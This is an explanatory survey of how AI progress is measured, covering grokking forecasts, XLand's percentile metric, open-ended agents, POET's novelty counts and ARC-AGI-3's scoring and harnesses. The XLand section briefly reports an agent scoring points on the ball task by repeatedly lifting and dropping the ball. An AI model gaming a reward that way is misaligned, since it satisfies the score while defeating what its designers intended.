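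Other signals come early but also appear when no jump follows. Since the finished networks represent numbers as waves, Mehendale and Chopra measured how wavelike the parameters became during training. This measure rose before the jump in nearly every successful transformer, but it also rose in all seven that failed and in five simpler networks trained on shuffled answers, which had no rule to find. If they had tested only networks that eventually generalised, the measure would have looked like a good early warning.

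This makes long lead times hard to interpret. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a method that forecast the jump in generalisation an average of 12,370 steps ahead across ten seeds. However, the signal's threshold for predicting a jump differed between tasks, and the experiments did not include language models. In a small test in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), a different detector raised an alarm in all four runs that generalised, but in only two of them before the jump. Its false-alarm rate was 50 per cent.

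Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested forecasts more strictly, using 466 runs and counting false alarms in runs where the ability never appeared. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs that could not generalise, and so failed a test that Howe had specified in advance. In the arithmetic runs, no method kept false alarms down to 5 per cent. Some runs that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps.

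### Delayed generalisation in language models

The division network was trained on the same few thousand equations repeatedly, while a large language model is trained on most of its text about once. The language model therefore has no clear moment at which it has memorised everything. Its training text may also contain many examples similar to a test question, which makes it hard to hold anything out of training.

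Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable. They then matched groups of training texts with similar test questions and compared when the model mastered each. They reported "local" grokking in matched groups, rather than the single late jump across most of the data seen in the small networks. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), gives delays of 120,000 to 485,000 steps for mathematics.

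Li and colleagues also wanted to track generalisation without a test set. They studied OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each input through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in each layer. They measured how similar the routes through the experts were for different texts, and how smoothly each text's route passed from one layer to the next. Both measures kept changing after the loss on a text had settled. Across mathematics, computer code, common sense and science, both measures correlated with test accuracy, with absolute values all above 0.92.

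There are several reasons to doubt that this is grokking. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so the sorting itself produces a sudden rise in each group's score. They also focused on questions that the model eventually got right and texts that it memorised early, which makes a long delay easier to find. They had only ten saved versions of the model, about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest delay they reported is a single interval. Text can also count as "memorised" before the model has read it, if it is easy enough to predict.

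The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate. Li and colleagues calculated them from at most ten versions of the model, and only after accuracy had started to rise. On the science questions, training loss had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, but in the wrong direction, with higher loss accompanying higher accuracy. The routes may still be a useful sign of progress once it has begun, but the published correlations can't show whether the routes would reveal progress earlier or falsely indicate it in a model that never improves.

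Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also point out that Li and colleagues gave each saved model extra training before testing it, which makes it unclear how much the original training contributed. Li and colleagues also had no held-out set of the usual kind. Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute from grammar questions, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "this sketch" than to "this sketches". They searched the training text for the exact phrase in each question, then compared questions whose phrases appeared there with those whose phrases did not.

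On five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80 per cent accuracy on questions with familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps before they did on the other questions. Dividing the questions at random did not reproduce this gap. A continuous measure of the models' preferences mostly improved over the same period, so the 80 per cent pass mark doesn't fully explain the result.

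This is better evidence of a delay, but the delay is much milder than in the small networks. The models' overall loss was still falling, and they could have learned a rule from other sentences without seeing the exact phrase. A model that learns familiar phrases slightly before unfamiliar ones may be learning in the ordinary way. Muckatira and colleagues also took the five kinds of grammar from a set of 67, after excluding 19 that the models learned too early, 27 that they never learned reliably, and others that did not suit the method.

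Howe more successfully forecast a specific ability in small language models. When a sequence of tokens recurs, a model with this ability can continue it by copying what came next the first time. This ability relies on an earlier component that retrieves information about the previous token. In 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, the component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15 per cent of the training run. Howe then used a rule fixed in advance to make forecasts for two new set-ups, and these were right for 19 of 20 models.

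The forecast worked because researchers already knew which component to look for. But Howe made it fail by training models on an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The component appeared in all ten models that could not develop the ability, causing ten false alarms. Combining this signal with an early change in the models' behaviour removed the false alarms. The result is promising, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the method cannot be used to watch for an ability whose components nobody has identified.

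Some researchers hope that grokking could help when developers run out of new text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training could move a model from memorisation to understanding without more data. The small networks show that this can happen, but they had exact rules to find and enough examples to favour learning those rules over memorising. If Varma and colleagues are right, a model with too few examples of a skill will keep memorising them however long it trains. Nobody knows how many examples are enough for a skill such as summarising contracts. Developers who train agents in simulated worlds can instead keep generating new tasks, so that the agents have less chance to memorise them.

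## Agents trained in worlds with no single goal

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates both the terrain and the rules of the games that agents play. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a constantly changing selection of these games. They wanted agents that could play games not seen in training, and they said that even measuring such an agent's progress was an open research problem.

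An XLand game has up to three players, who share a walled area with platforms, ramps and movable objects such as yellow cubes and purple spheres. Each player's goal combines simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, whose goal is to stay out of sight. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step on which it meets its goal. The agent sees the world from its own position and is told its own goal, but not its score or the other players' goals.

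XLand has about 200 basic relations. If each goal has three alternatives, each made of three relations, there are more than 10^37 possible two-player games, before counting the different terrains. No agent can practise more than a tiny fraction of them, so Stooke and colleagues chose training games to suit each agent. The agent and a player that moved at random each tried every candidate game ten times. A game went into training only if the agent rarely scored high on it, the agent reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. One possible setting excluded any game in which the agent scored more than 450 points in any of its ten tries.

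As the agent improves, the training process replaces easy games with harder ones, so the agent's average score can stay level even while it keeps learning. This makes the training score almost useless for tracking progress. The researchers instead had to test the agent on a fixed set of games and decide how to combine thousands of scores.

### Percentiles instead of an average

Averaging points across games does not work because some games offer far more points than others. Suppose a player in one game starts next to the sphere it has to stay near, and can earn 900 points. In another game it has to build a ramp first, and no player can earn more than 90. Going from 450 to 540 points in the easy game raises the average as much as going from complete failure (0 points) to perfect play (90 points) in the hard one.

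Dividing each score by the best possible score would fix this problem. But an average over thousands of games would still hide complete failure on a few dozen of them, and there was no agreed mix of games to average over. Looking only at the agent's worst game wouldn't work either, because random generation produces some impossible games. Every agent scores 0 on those, so the worst score would never change however much the agent learned.

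Stooke and colleagues wanted an agent that failed completely on as few games as possible, and they preferred broad ability to narrow expertise. Their measure has four steps:

1. For each game, find the agent's average score over many worlds, against the co-players that give it the most trouble.
2. Divide this by the best score known, which is the highest score that any mixture of existing agents can guarantee in that game.
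3. Sort the results from worst to best and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 0th percentile is the agent's worst game and the 50th is its median.
4. Call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

Suppose that four agents play the same five games and get these scores after the second step:

| Agent | Scores on games 1 to 5 | Mean | Worst game | Median |
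|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 1, 1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A has a higher mean than B because it plays two games perfectly, although it scores nothing on the other three. At every percentile from the 0th to the 50th, A scores 0 and B scores 0.35, so B is better. If higher percentiles were included, A's two perfect games would count, and neither agent would be better than the other. Stopping at the median therefore lets an agent with broader ability rank above an expert in a minority of games.

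The measure doesn't rank B against C, because B has the higher minimum score and C has the higher median. D does better than B on two games and worse on none, but they tie because D's advantage is entirely in the half of the scores that the measure excludes.

Sorting also discards which game each score came from. An agent that scored 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1 would count as better than D, even though it would be much worse at the first two games. A user who cared about those games would prefer D.

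The choice of games still affects the result, just as the choice of weights affects an average. If the designers split each of A's two good games into two versions, A would score 1 on four games out of seven. Its median would then rise from 0 to 1, so B would no longer count as better.

Nobody knows the best possible score in most XLand games, so the standard in the second step comes from the agents themselves. An agent that earns 300 points scores 75 per cent if the best known result is 400 points, but 50 per cent once another agent reaches 600. During training, Stooke and colleagues updated the standard with each new generation of agents, so an agent's score could fall even if its play had not changed. For their published results, they took the standard from a fixed group of older agents, so a new agent could score more than 100 per cent.

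The researchers still sometimes needed a single number to compare agents. Training ran for five generations, each after the first learning partly from the best agent of the previous one, and a measure that leaves some agents unranked can't always identify the best. After each of the first two generations, they picked the agent that scored at least one point on the most tasks. After that, they picked the agent with the highest 10th-percentile score.

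### Results in XLand

The final test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven different co-players. Training never included these games.

| | Best agent after 2 generations | Best agent after 5 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one point | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

Over three more generations of training, the share of tasks on which the agent scored at all rose by only four percentage points, while its 10th percentile more than tripled. Someone who followed only the share would have concluded that the extra training had achieved very little. A task counted toward it if the agent scored a single point out of 900, so it could not show whether the agent had become good at the games. In the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues had trained for this kind of minimal success by rewarding the agent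 for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which encouraged it to explore.

The score in the first row also could rise almost no further. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the final agent scored nothing and judged all of them impossible even for a person. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent scored on every other test task. This is a strong result, though the researchers decided which tasks were impossible after seeing where the agent failed. In a similar task that they wrote by hand, the other player follows the agent around, so the agent only has to lead it to the right floor. The agent never managed this, so it would probably have failed some of the excluded tasks even if they had been possible.

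The test games were also fairly similar to the training games, since software built both from the same relations. Stooke and colleagues excluded games and worlds from training if they were too similar to those in the test. They limited the test to games that a person could understand quickly, and split it evenly between cooperative and competitive ones. These choices are sensible, but XLand doesn't require them.

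The designers' judgement matters even more in a second test of 42 hand-written tasks, which included capture the flag, king of the hill and stopping a ball from rolling down a slope. They wanted tasks that were easier to interpret and situations that rarely or never occurred in training. For this test they reported a plain average of 585 points out of 900. The agent never scored on some tasks, such as crossing a chasm or building several ramps to climb several floors. Adding ten more tasks on which the agent scored nothing would have lowered the average to about 473.

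An agent's score also doesn't always show how it plays. In the ball task, the agent earns points while it isn't holding the ball and the ball isn't at the bottom of the slope. A fourth-generation agent kept lifting the ball and dropping it, which earned points while the ball was in the air. A fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and often pinned it against a wall with its body, which is much closer to what the designers intended.

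Low scores on the hand-written tasks were a poor guide to how quickly the agent could learn them. On a selection of these tasks, it earned 39 per cent of the maximum at first and 77 per cent after 100 million more steps of training on each task. A new agent given only the 100 million steps earned about 9 per cent, and nothing on most tasks. The trained agent also failed at first on an easier version of the task of leading another player, but it learned to do this consistently. The extra training took about 30 minutes but covered about 111,000 games, or about five months of play at normal speed.

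Another way to measure progress is to have an agent play earlier versions of itself. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent during training and had them play each other at hide-and-seek, a game the agent had not trained on. Later versions generally did better in both roles, but the improvement alternated between hiding and seeking several times. An evaluator who tested only one role would have seen progress stop and then start again.

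### Agents that choose their own goals

An XLand agent gets its goals from a generator that its designers built, whereas an autotelic agent generates its own. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a pair (z, R). z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a block should end up. R is a function that measures how close the agent is to achieving it, such as the distance between the block and those coordinates.

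A robot arm that works this way looks at the table, picks a target position for the block, and tries to push the block there. It computes its own reward from how far the block is from the target and stores the attempt in memory. If the block ended up somewhere else, the agent can count the attempt as a success at reaching that position. This technique is called hindsight learning. The agent then adjusts its behaviour and picks another goal. In the simplest agents, the designer supplies the possible goals and the reward function, and the agent only chooses which goal to pursue. More advanced agents also learn how to describe goals, which goals to consider, and how to tell when they have reached one.

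These choices can leave two agents without a common task. One agent might describe its goals as block positions and learn to put a block anywhere on a table. Another might describe its goals in sentences and practise "grow any blue object" in a simulated garden. The first cannot take a sentence as a goal, and the second may never have seen a block. Their success rates are not comparable because each is measured on a different set of goals. Even two copies of the same agent can learn different skills if early luck leads them to practise different things.

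Colas and colleagues would ideally have a person set goals for the trained agent, find out what it is good at, and judge how wide and deep its abilities are. They admit that science also needs more objective measures, and they list several. One is how much of its world an agent has explored, but an agent can visit every square of a maze without learning to open any of the doors. Experimenters sometimes instead count only the interactions they consider interesting, such as those with objects.

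Another substitute is a set of held-out goals that the experimenter chooses, which gives every agent the same test. Colas and colleagues warn that this biases the result towards goals the experimenter considers relevant. The test also favours agents that happened to spend their time on goals close to the held-out ones, and an agent that became expert at something else may score zero.

Colas and colleagues also cite an argument by Stanley and Soros (2016) that subjective judgement belongs in the evaluation of open-ended systems. People want such a system to keep producing new things that interest them, and no formula defines what is interesting. Human judges can notice achievements that nobody thought to list beforehand. But they can disagree, and they may tire of a skill that the agent is still improving. Their ratings are a reasonable measure for a system meant to produce art or games, but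 a weaker one for a system that has to do useful work.

### Free play followed by assigned tasks

The REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) competition lets a simulated robot arm explore without tasks or rewards, then tests it on tasks it has not seen before. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes the two phases. In the first, the arm has about 21 hours of simulated time at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. In the second, it gets 50 tasks. For each task, it sees how the objects should be arranged and has 50 seconds to move them there from a different arrangement. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the first phase to childhood, when curiosity guides much of what people learn, and the second to adulthood, when they use what they learned to solve practical problems.

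The score for each object depends on d, its final distance from the target:

score = e^(−cd)

The constant c is set so that an object 10 centimetres from its target scores 0.25, which means the score halves every five centimetres. An object exactly on target scores 1, and one 20 centimetres away scores about 0.06. The score for a task is the sum of its objects' scores, up to a maximum of 3, and the final score is the average over the 50 tasks.

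On this graded scale, a robot that learns only to nudge the can in roughly the right direction scores a little higher than before. But a useless robot also scores above zero, because some objects start near their targets by luck, so designers have to compare a robot's score with chance. Cartoni and colleagues report that their designs were the first to do better than chance. They began with easier versions of the task, in which the robot had one object, was given the object's position and used ready-made movements. They then removed these simplifications step by step.

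The robot can still learn during the exam, but 50 seconds is too short for that to help much, so the score mostly measures what it learned in its free time. The score can also be used to compare robots that practised quite different goals. However, all 50 tasks involve moving objects to particular places. A robot that spent its 21 hours learning to roll the can along the table without dropping it would get credit only if this helped it reach the target arrangements. The score also doesn't count which way up the objects are, although Cartoni and colleagues expect a robot that can control this to usually place them better.

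Colas and colleagues recommend treating this kind of exam as a proxy for an agent's abilities, not as the purpose of its free time. They point out that human curiosity did not evolve to prepare people for any specific future task either.

### Counting newly solved problems

Some systems invent their own test problems, which gives another way to measure progress. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a program that creates obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them. It makes new courses by copying existing ones and changing them at random, and favours the ones least like those it has already used. It also tries agents from one course on others, because a skill learned on one may help with another.

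*Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced a measure for such systems called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. As *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains, a new environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- it is neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates it;
- some agent eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes trivial courses, and the second excludes impossible ones. A rising count means the system is still finding and solving new problems. The evaluator does not have to write a list of test tasks, and the scale has no maximum.

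The count can also mislead early in a run. The original POET and the enhanced version had similar counts at first, but after about 20,000 iterations the original's levelled off, while the enhanced version's kept rising with little sign of slowing. The original could build courses only from a few kinds of regularly shaped obstacles, so it gradually ran out of new courses. The early counts alone gave no reason to prefer the enhanced version. Someone who examined how each program built its courses could have predicted that the original would run out, though probably not when.

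Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, object that novelty can increase without an increase in ability. They imagine a process that trains an agent on an endless series of new mazes and keeps enlarging the agent's memory so that it can cope with them. The process would score highly for novelty, but the agent would only be able to solve mazes. ANNECS has the same weakness, because its count goes up whenever a new maze is difficult at first and the agent eventually solves it.

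The maze agent learns to solve mazes that it could not solve before, but Jiang and colleagues object to treating that improvement as progress towards general intelligence. They extend the objection to richer worlds, pointing out that an agent's ability to do everything in the video game Minecraft is no reason to trust it to drive a car. They suggest that a better measure would account for both how an agent behaves and how different its tasks are from one another. That requires a way to measure the difference between tasks that works in every domain, which they leave as an open problem.

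Jiang and colleagues propose keeping the search for new training problems close to a set of tasks that people care about. This should keep the search from producing endless mazes, but somebody has to choose those tasks. They acknowledge that this restriction may also exclude strange problems that would have taught the agent something useful.

They also define one system as more general than another if it reaches a set threshold on more tasks and does at least as well as the other on every task where the other reaches the threshold. In the five-game example, agent A is more general than agent B if the threshold is 0.5, because A passes two games and B passes none. If the threshold is 0.3, neither is more general, because B passes all five games but does worse than A on the first two. With the same ten scores, A can rank higher, B can rank higher, or the two can be unranked, depending on the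 rule.

### Language models without an assigned task

Recent agents that set their own tasks are often built on a language model, so they start with far more knowledge than an XLand agent or the robot at its table. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one that has a long-term memory and can read a user's messages and feedback, but decides for itself which task to attempt next. Its designers still influence its goals through the instructions they give it, even if these are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* therefore treats such agents' freedom as a matter of how their behaviour appears, within limits the designers set.

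Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave language-model agents much more time without an assigned task. They connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read a text description of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the assistant's working context was cleared, leaving only the files it had written. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there, with a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored. The researchers also ran five agents without that file and with shorter instructions, to see how much the agents' behaviour depended on the file.

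The agents started alike but spent their time differently. Most climbed the hills, some set up the cubes as bowling pins, and one spelled its name. Agent 9 compared throwing cubes from the ground with throwing them in mid-air and found that the mid-air throws went much higher. Some agents occasionally did nothing, replying with only a full stop each time an automatic prompt asked them to continue.

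Cloos and colleagues first measured variety. They drew up a list of activities from recordings of the agents, then had a language model label each run and counted how many kinds of activity appeared. As they note, an activity missing from this fixed list cannot add to the count. They also had a language model rate episodes from 0 to 100 for four signs of play, such as make-believe and self-made rules, with examples of human play as a guide. They hid which model had produced each run. This method takes less human effort than the human judgement that Stanley and Soros recommend, but a language model may give higher ratings to behaviour that resembles what people write about play. Each agent's score was the sum of its episode ratings, so an agent with many modest episodes could score higher than one with a few excellent ones.

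Two of the agents show why variety is a poor measure of ability. Agent 12 spent most of its 30 hours arranging objects into shapes, including a compass, a butterfly and a sailboat. A count of its different pictures would have kept rising, but it never stood on a raised platform. It was also the only agent that did not record the combination of jumping and moving that the others used to climb. Agent 9 had learned to climb and throw well, but in its second 15 hours it too settled into laying out a new pattern every hour.

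The agents' own notes were another source of evidence. Eight agents wrote that they had climbed the Spire, the island's highest point, and the recordings confirmed it. But notes can be wrong: Agent 9 wrote as fact that it could not place the rock, then discovered hours later that it could if it tried at a greater height. The length of the notes does not measure learning either, since the files grew roughly steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything.

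Cloos and colleagues then tested ability directly with four assigned goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. As in the robot competition, the agents had free time first and an exam afterwards. Agents with 30 hours on the island generally did better than agents with none. Deleting the notes about a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. These edits are better evidence than the score comparison alone, because they show which piece of knowledge made the difference. The underlying model did not change, so what the agents had learned was in their files.

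The exam shows that free time helped, but not whether it helped more than 30 hours of practice at building towers would have. Testing that would require the kind of fixed-budget comparison that Bieger and colleagues describe. The agents also already knew about bowling, towers and constellations from their training text, so much of the variety in their activities on the island came from what people have written. An agent without that background might do far less in its first 30 hours and still be learning.

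Some agents found an effective technique that the island's designers had not known was possible. No list of tasks written beforehand could have included it, but an exam could reward it if it helped with one of the four goals. The researchers told the agents these goals in the exam. A designer can also set a goal and leave the agent to work it out, as in ARC-AGI-3.

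## ARC-AGI-3, a test that does not state the goal

Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by adding data or built-in knowledge, so Chollet proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may have had millions of practice games or rules its designers worked out.

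His formula is an average over a range of tasks. Leaving aside the different ways in which training might go, each task contributes

value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The value is the level of skill multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. The other terms are fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
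- *Experience* is the part that new and relevant information supplies during training.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part still missing if someone combines the starting state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.2. The first starts with 0.6 of the program and gets 0.2 from training, so its efficiency is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The second starts with 0.1 and gets 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. They would score equally on a test of final skill, but the second is twice as efficient on Chollet's measure.

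Nobody can calculate these fractions for a real system, because all three depend on the length of a shortest program, which also makes Legg and Hutter's measure impossible to compute. Chollet suggests that developers aim for a "computable approximation". He also accepts that the range of tasks and their values are subjective, so somebody still has to choose the weights in the formula.

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximates the idea with puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help much. Language models did poorly for years, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's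 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, suspects that some models practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the puzzles came as grids of numbers, with no mention of colours or of the benchmark. Gemini's written reasoning still used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation wanted its next test to be harder to prepare for.

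### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize tells each model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

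In one public game, code-named ls20, the player must move around a map and carry a symbol to another object. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the symbol must first go through several transformations until it matches. A new player has to discover all of this by trying things.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and it gives the player a chance to learn the basics. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that nobody could get through the later levels by luck.

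ARC-AGI-3's designers could not calculate how much prior knowledge each player had, so they tried to make it equally useful to everyone. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. This is a rough, practical version of Chollet's comparison of program lengths.

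Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules.

### What people scored

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458). Each received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of about ten players finished every level. The designers revised or dropped the others, and 135 of 414 candidates made the final set.

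ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game. On the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. An AI system could therefore do better than a typical person well before it reached 100 per cent.

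### Squared efficiency

The score for a level is

(h/a)²

where h is the human baseline, in actions, and a is the number of actions the agent took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

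ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for each level at 115 per cent. The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent. The score for a game is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

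Scores from a contest on an early version, held in the summer of 2025, show how much efficiency matters. One agent, Blind Squirrel, completed 13 levels of the test games in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71 per cent. Another, Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only five levels but scored higher, at 8.04 per cent, with 11,890 actions. The winner scored 12.58 per cent by learning which clicks changed the screen and otherwise trying moves roughly at random. ARC Prize admitted that some of these early games were too easy to solve by brute force.

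By April 2026, ARC Prize had also changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player's action count to the median among players who completed the level. Suppose five people completed a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent took 20. The agent would score 25 per cent against the old baseline of 10 and 49 per cent against the new baseline of 14. ARC Prize made the change because a lucky early choice could decide who came second on at least one level. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one weak level would not keep an otherwise excellent player below 100.

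ARC Prize estimated the combined effect at about half a percentage point, more than any leading model had scored at release. The original scores below come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the revised scores come from the April version of ARC Prize's paper.

| Model | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
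| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. GPT-5.4's score fell, which an easier baseline can't explain, so something else must have changed too. The gaps between the models' scores were tiny. With 55 games, matching the baseline on the first level of one more game adds about 0.09 points, so the ranking depended on a few first levels.

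### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

These are the best results at four points in 2026 on the semi-private games, all with the same minimal software around the model:

| Model | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model before GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.4 per cent. Anyone who extended the trend until then would have forecast almost no progress. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different software that kept more of the model's earlier work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) still describes Astra's scores as record-breaking.

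ARC Prize wrongly expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the better software took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that the leading models tend either to fail at a game or, once they work out its rules, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

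The early scores may have stayed so low partly because the games require several abilities at once. ARC Prize lists four: exploring, working out the rules, identifying the goal and planning how to reach it. A model that does three of these well may still complete nothing beyond the first level, so it would score about the same as a model that can do none of them. Goertzel and Wigmore had the same worry about systems with missing components. Their argument fits a single game better than the whole benchmark, because different games are hard in different ways and a model's average can rise as it solves more of them.

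### How much the scoring rule hid

Different performances can produce a score near 0.5 per cent. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score one-ninth of 1/21, or about 0.5 per cent. An agent that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in ten, and completed no other levels, would get almost the same score.

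But the scoring rule can explain only part of the low scores. ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 per cent, of full credit. Full credit for every level it completed would therefore have raised Opus 4.6's score at most 25-fold, to 12.5 per cent. The model must have failed to complete most of the later levels, which carry the most weight.

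### The effect of the harness

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. ARC Prize at first excluded custom harnesses from its official results because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever wrote the software. It supported this decision with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

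The paper takes this as evidence that success with a custom harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the paper also says that neither of these games was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one unfamiliar game. The example also shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game on which its official score was zero.

A well-designed harness can have an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, where its official score was 13.3. ARC Prize had not verified this result. The harness reran games with low scores at a stronger setting and kept the better score. It also supplied an approach that the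 model would otherwise have had to find itself.

OpenAI complained that the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's memory. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

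OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and produced a sixth as much text. News reports compared the 38.3 with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus 5's score was on the harder semi-private games.

Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost.

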